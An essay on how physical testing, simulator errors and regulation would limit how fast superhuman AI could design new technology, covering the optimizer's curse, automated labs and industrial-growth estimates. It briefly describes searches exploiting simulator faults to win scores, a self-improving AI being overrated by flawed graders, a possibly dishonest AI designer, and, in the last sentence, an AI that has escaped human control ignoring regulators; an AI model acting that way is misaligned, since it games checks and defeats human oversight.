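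A physical test is valuable as a checker because it doesn't depend on what anyone has read. In the opening example, a test that revealed three-quarters of the flaws in the common gap would reduce the flaws that get through from 2% to 0.5%, even though it misses more flaws than any of the five checkers. But the test has to use realistic conditions, which the 787's nail test did not.

### Choosing the best of many simulations

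Fast simulation lets a designer compare a million designs and build only the one with the highest score, but that score will tend to be too high. Suppose three designs are equally good, and the simulator's score for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be 0.85 too high on average, even though the simulator isn't biased towards any design. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

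Real designs differ in merit, so a high score is partly deserved. Let true merit vary among the designs with a standard deviation of 1, and let the simulator's error have a standard deviation of σ. If both are normally distributed and independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), and on average a fraction σ²/(1 + σ²) of any score is error. Write mₙ for the expected highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's expected overestimate is then

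σ² / √(1 + σ²) × mₙ

and its expected true merit is mₙ / √(1 + σ²). For σ = 0.5:

| Designs compared | Winner's score | True merit | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 0.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.44 | 4.35 | 1.09 |

The larger search nearly doubles both the overestimate and the true merit of the winning design. Under these assumptions, a designer should keep searching but expect the winner to be worse than its score.

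The designer can also correct the scores. Here a fifth of each score is error on average, so multiplying every score by 0.8 removes the expected error. The correction can change the ranking when the simulator is less reliable for some designs than for others. A familiar design with a score of 3 and σ = 0.5 has an expected merit of 2.4, while an unusual one with a score of 4 and σ = 1 has an expected merit of 2. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler use a method of this kind, hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

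To make this correction, the designer has to estimate σ from physical tests or from calculations it trusts more. Simulations can easily be wrong. In 2007, Smith and Winkler corrected their own paper because an error in their simulation model had produced wrong numbers in one figure, though their conclusions still held.

### Faults that reward the wrong design

The table applies when very large errors almost never happen, but a fault in the simulator can make them much more common. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers a fault that adds 10 to its score without changing its merit. Among 100 designs, usually none triggers it, and the winner's expected merit is still 2.22. Among 10,000 designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one does, and such a design would almost certainly win, so the winner's expected merit falls to about 1.4.

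A million designs include about 100 that trigger the fault, and these get the 100 highest scores. The winner is the best-looking of those, so its expected merit is about 2.24, the same as if the designer had compared only 100 designs without the fault, and the larger search has brought no benefit. If triggering the fault usually makes a design worse in reality, the larger search could do harm. A search that improves a design step by step may find a fault even sooner, because it moves towards higher scores.

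*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects cases of this from programs that evolve designs by making random changes and keeping those with the best scores. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim fast. His simulator calculated their movement crudely, and some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly. The simulator's errors built up and drove them forward at unrealistic speeds.

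A part that swings back and forth on a spring shows how such errors can add energy. Suppose the part has an angular frequency ω and the program uses the simplest method with a time step h. Without friction, each step multiplies the part's energy by

1 + (ωh)²

If ωh is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps. If the part moves ten times more slowly, doubling takes about 7,000. The search therefore rewards fast twitching, although no real muscle could get energy this way.

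In another case in the collection, evolved designs exploited a shortcut in how the simulator set its time step. The 32 stories were chosen from 90 submissions partly because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens.

A designer could catch the swimmers' trick without a physical test, by checking whether energy is conserved or by shortening the time step. Unmodeled physics is harder to catch. Suppose an AI has to make a thin-walled tube as stiff as possible from a fixed amount of metal, and its simulator calculates only bending. If the tube has radius r and its metal has a cross-sectional area A, its bending stiffness is

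E · A · r² / 2

so the AI makes the tube wider and its wall thinner. Making it four times as wide makes it 16 times as stiff. But a thin wall of thickness t crumples at a stress of roughly 0.6 · E · t / r. The wall is now a quarter as thick and the radius four times as large, so the crumpling stress falls to a sixteenth of what it was.

A superhuman designer would know about crumpling and include it. But if the missing effect were one nobody had recorded, the search would lead to the same kind of mistake. Tests on the original thick-walled tubes might not have revealed the problem, because crumpling became important only when the AI moved the design away from them.

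### Margins, robust designs and tests of the winner

Engineers usually protect against simulation errors with a safety margin, which adds weight and expense. To halve the bending stress in a solid rectangular beam, they have to make it twice as wide or 41% deeper. A footbridge can usually accommodate such a margin, but a spacecraft may not be able to, and NIF's designers had little room for one. The margin also has to cover the kind of failure that occurs. A tube designed for twice the expected bending load could still crumple if its crumpling strength had fallen by a factor of 16.

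Another option is robust design, which means choosing a design whose predicted performance changes little when the assumptions change. Suppose design A scores 10 if friction has its expected value and 4 if friction is twice as high, while design B scores 8 and 7. A designer unsure about the friction may reasonably give up 2 points in the expected case and choose B. Varying the assumptions can also expose designs that exploit a fault in the simulator. If a simulated swimmer slows down when the time step is halved, it was probably gaining energy from a numerical error. But the designer can only vary the assumptions it knows it has made. Robust design also takes more computing, because testing a million designs under 20 sets of assumptions requires 20 million simulations, though the designer can avoid most of them by checking only the finalists.

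A second simulator can help too, as when Wei and colleagues checked their AI's channel layouts with a conventional solver. Suppose each simulator overrates one design in 10,000 and their faults are independent. Both would overrate only one design in 100 million, so a search of a million would probably contain none. But if a tenth of each simulator's faults are shared, both would overrate about ten designs in the million. The search would select one of those ten, which makes a small shared blind spot much more dangerous.

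Physically testing the winning design is a more direct remedy, and it takes far fewer tests than comparing a million designs. If the 100 overrated designs in the earlier example all depend on the same fault, a single test could expose it, and the designer could correct the simulator and search again. If they depend on five different faults, the designer might need five rounds of building and testing, because each fault could stay hidden until the designer had fixed the one before it.

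## How much physical testing would slow rapid capability gain

Five rounds of building and testing could take a week or a decade, so knowing the number of rounds isn't enough to estimate how much they would delay a superhuman designer.

### Six years of thought and eight rounds of tests

Suppose a project takes people C years of thinking, plus n rounds of tests that must follow one another and last τ years each. If an AI thinks s times as fast, the total time is

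C/s + nτ

If a new engine needs six years of thought and eight half-year rounds of tests, people finish it in ten years. An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast does the thinking in about two days, but the tests still take four years.

| Change | Thinking | Testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 4 years | 1 |
| Thought 1,000 times as fast | 2 days | 4 years | 2.5 |
| Also half as many rounds | 2 days | 2 years | 5 |
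| Also rounds half as long | 2 days | 1 year | 9.9 |

Even infinitely fast thought would make the project only 2.5 times as fast if the tests took just as long. To finish a hundred times as fast as people, the AI would have to complete the project in 36.5 days, which leaves about 34 days for four rounds of tests, or eight and a half days each.

The formula treats C as fixed, but the methods that Yudkowsky and Soares list use extra thinking to reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the AI does 600 years' worth of thinking instead of six, and this removes six of the eight rounds. The thinking then takes seven months and the remaining tests take a year, so the project takes 1.6 years instead of four. A fast thinker benefits from replacing tests with thinking until the only tests left are ones that thinking can't replace.

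### Testing in parallel

With enough laboratories, a designer can test a hundred versions of a part in the time it takes to test one. It can also reduce the number of rounds by building prototypes for the next round before it has the results of the current one. Suppose each round tests ten options, and the best one determines what to try next. Covering two rounds at once would take 10 × 10 = 100 prototypes, and covering all eight would take 100 million. The designer would also have to list the options in advance, so a kind of failure it hadn't thought of would still require another round.

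Parallel tests work well for failures that happen at random. Testing a hundred batteries for a month gives as much evidence about such failures as testing one battery for a hundred months, but it may reveal nothing about a fault that appears only after five years of use.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. With a sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line, they could try many changes at once. An AI-built simulator that was accurate about those changes could therefore save time even if a final physical test were still needed.

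Many models of research assume that extra researchers partly duplicate one another's work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the rate of progress depends on research effort raised to a power λ. If λ is ½, a hundred times as much effort makes progress ten times as fast. Trammell objects that in such models, enough researchers could still produce any speed of progress. He thinks the tools available at any moment limit that speed, though better tools can later raise the limit.

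### Better AI software

Some gains in capability need no physical tests, because researchers can improve AI software with experiments on computers. But better chips need factories, and more robots need metal, motors and power. New technologies, such as molecular manufacturing, may depend on physics in conditions that nobody has tested.

An experiment on AI software runs the actual program, so researchers can't leave out any physics that matters. The failures of bridges and batteries are therefore a poor guide to how fast AI software can improve. But like engineers who rely on models, AI researchers often try an idea on a small network and hope it will work on a large one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says that small experiments may reveal little about the largest systems, although researchers can already extrapolate from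 very small ones in some cases. If an extrapolation fails, they need a larger run on more chips, but they don't need a laboratory.

These experiments still take time. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes two systems in which AI agents ran machine-learning experiments. One went through more than 60 rounds of 9 to 19 hours each, which would take at least three to seven weeks if run one after another. The other ran more than 150 experiments in three weeks. People still designed the evaluations and decided when to change direction.

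*SplatLab* (October 2026) presents an AI system for research on a method of reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. It claims that the system does in days what takes a graduate student months, and that the speed of the graphics chips now limits how fast the research goes. The field is narrow and has a clear numerical score, so the result may not carry over to research whose success is harder to measure.

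The leading companies also report rapid automation. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. These are the company's own figures, and they measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

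Chan and colleagues think full automation could accelerate progress. This depends partly on whether better software adds research capacity faster than new ideas become harder to find. They measure this with a number r, and progress accelerates if r stays above 1. Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

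Something other than physical testing might well slow capability gain. Training a leading AI system can take three months or more, so if each generation needed a run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, however fast the researchers thought. Developers may avoid some of this delay by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving the same model. Coordination among AI agents could also be a problem. Trammell points out that copies of an AI tend to share biases, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

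Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that software research alone wouldn't make AI good at everything, because AI learns what it can practise and a data centre offers little practice at most tasks. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine. He also warns that scores can mislead. On one coding benchmark, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An AI that improved itself against such scores could be overrated, like the designs in the previous section.

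This objection is only partly convincing for engineering. An AI can practise stress calculations against a reliable solver and test its judgement on old accident reports. It would have more trouble learning which simplifications are safe in a machine unlike any before it, because neither the solver nor the reports contain the answer. Software research might therefore produce a superhuman designer of ordinary bridges well before a superhuman designer of fusion capsules.

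### Chips, robots and factories

Developers can use better software almost immediately, but Chan and colleagues say better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. Testing accounts for only part of that time. Suppose a chip goes through five versions and each takes four months to make. A designer whose first version works saves 16 months but still waits four months for the chip, and longer for a data centre to house it. Making more chips of an existing design requires no new design tests.

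The same is true of much industrial growth. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work. He used official US tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, and assumed no new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. Output could then double about every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Growth would start more slowly because few suitable robots exist today. Electricity generation, for instance, would take about four years to double the first time.

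Binder's economy would need relatively few physical tests because it mostly copies machines that already work. Factories would have to test whether robots could do each job, but they could run many of those tests at once. His estimate is good evidence that industry could expand quickly without new physics, if AI can do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the analysis showed that such an expansion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

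*The AI industrial explosion, part 3*, from Binder's longer series, estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, partly from cheaper, shorter-lived equipment. Construction delays matter more at that speed. If an economy would grow at a rate g₀ with no delay, and new equipment takes L years to build, its actual growth rate g satisfies

g = g₀ · e^(−gL)

A half-year delay lengthens a 12-month doubling time to about 16 months, an increase of a third, and a six-month doubling time to about nine months, an increase of more than half.

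Forethought, an organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, has considered even faster growth. In its podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. They describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers, a second in which machines reproduce without human help, and a third with atomically precise manufacturing.

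Testing could become a serious obstacle to new designs if production grew very quickly. Suppose a new robot needs a six-month endurance test. If factories doubled in number every week and resources lasted, their number would grow about 67-million-fold before the test ended. Their owners could keep copying the old robot, choose a new one that is faster to test, or skip the test and accept the risk.

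### Near-light-speed spacecraft and molecular machines

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher who forecasts a vast population of superhuman AIs that invent new technologies and build more powerful successors. She thinks that within a year or two they will probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology".

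Two years is enough time for about a hundred one-week rounds of tests but only four half-year rounds. Some tests would take longer than two years. A spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light would take more than eight years to reach the nearest star, so the AIs would have to launch without having seen one survive the trip, though they could still test its engine and shielding separately.

In their July 2026 Epoch essay, which gives only their own views, JS Denain and Anson Ho think AI could quite plausibly leave human experts far behind soon after it automates AI research. But they complain that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult the promised technologies are. They propose precisely defining one technology, such as a probe that copies itself in other star systems. Researchers would then estimate how long the project would take, given a stated number of AIs, how fast they think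 and what equipment they control.

That estimate depends largely on n and τ. A project with 40 rounds of tests takes nine months if each round lasts a week, but ten years if each lasts three months. We can't judge Cotra's forecast without some idea of these numbers, and an AI's intelligence doesn't determine them by itself.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that such estimates are hopeless with the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In 1903 he showed that liquid fuels could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel. If the exhaust leaves at speed u, the ratio of the rocket's fuelled weight to its empty weight must be

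e^(v/u)

for it to reach speed v, ignoring gravity and air. To reach 9 kilometres per second with exhaust at 4.5, the ratio is about 7.4. With exhaust at 1.5, it is about 400, and almost nothing would be left for the rocket itself.

Tsiolkovsky was right, but another 41 years passed before a rocket reached space. Some of the delay came from a lack of money and interest, so we can't infer from it how many tests were necessary. Denain and Ho admit that they chose successful examples, and say their method is better at finding a plausible route than at predicting a date. The National Ignition Facility had a detailed route to ignition in 2010, but its scientists still needed more than a decade of experiments to get there.

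To model an AI much smarter than we are, Denain and Ho suggest starting with a billion AIs that match top human experts. If those could build molecular machines in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, we would at least learn which obstacles a smarter AI would have to overcome.

Molecular manufacturing means building objects by putting molecules or atoms in chosen positions. The engineering record is more relevant to it than to AI software, because a designer would be working with unfamiliar parts in untested conditions. The designer would also have to simplify the simulations, because accurate quantum calculations are too slow for large groups of atoms.

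However, the tests could be quick. Molecules move fast, and a drop of liquid can hold trillions of copies of the same one. These copies also don't vary the way castings and bolted joints do. If the designer could make and measure each version within a day, a project could need many rounds of testing and still finish sooner than a new aircraft.

Chan and colleagues take an intelligence explosion very seriously, but they are less confident than Cotra that new technology would follow quickly. They say even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a century of technological progress in a decade. That is roughly the tenfold speed-up in the last row of the table, which required half as many rounds of tests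 and half as much time for each.

### Automated laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, turns it into instructions for machines, and uses the result to choose the next one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a review from August 2026, reports their use in chemistry, materials and protein engineering. One system, SAMPLE, repeatedly designed, made and tested proteins.

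These laboratories can remove much of the waiting between steps. A robot can work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. But if a round includes five days of waiting for staff and a two-day chemical reaction, removing all the waiting makes the round only 3.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, the designer has to find a faster reaction or a different test.

The A-Lab attempted more than three compounds a day, but people later had to correct its analysis of what it had made. The September 2026 review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore treats the A-Lab's results as evidence that the parts of an automated laboratory can work together, rather than as a reliable count of new materials. The review also describes Coscientist, which combined the language model GPT-4 with document search, code and laboratory equipment.

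So far, this is good evidence that AI can run parts of the cycle of designing, making and testing with a limited set of equipment, but weak evidence about testing whole machines. A laboratory that heats powders automatically can't assemble a jet engine, which would require different robots.

Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than in a chat window. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that a wrong command can break equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger. The AI may have to check each command carefully, though this would take little time if it thinks very fast.

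### Tests that society requires

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast better AI methods can become useful products. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades. In both cases, developers used each improvement to collect better data for the next, but safety limited how much the car companies could expand their tests each time.

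To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, a company must drive them about 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars could do this in a year if each drove 100,000 miles, but the company would have to put all of them on public roads before anyone knew how safe they were.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar limit wherever AI has to learn from experiments on people or organizations, from drug trials to economic policy. They think societies probably won't let developers expand such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that an AI can't remove these outside obstacles by improving its own design.

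This is a good argument that cars and medicines will arrive more slowly than better AI software, but a weaker one that the software itself will improve slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow software improvement, since they say AI's effects would be gradual even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Even a perfect simulator can't get a product approved in less than two years if a regulator insists on a two-year trial, which is one of the human constraints Amodei describes. The trial may still be useful to the regulator, who knows less than the AI that designed the product and may not be able to follow its reasoning. It also offers some protection if the AI is mistaken or dishonest. Regulators might accept more simulations after seeing many of their predictions come true, but building that record would take physical tests.

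In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder estimates that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. He expects regulation to slow industrial growth without stopping it, because factories would move to places that allowed them and other governments would fear falling behind. This argument is more persuasive for factories than for their products, because a company that wants to sell an airliner in the United States has to satisfy American regulators wherever it builds the plane. An AI that had escaped human control would not wait for regulators' approval, so only the tests it needed for its own purposes would slow it down.
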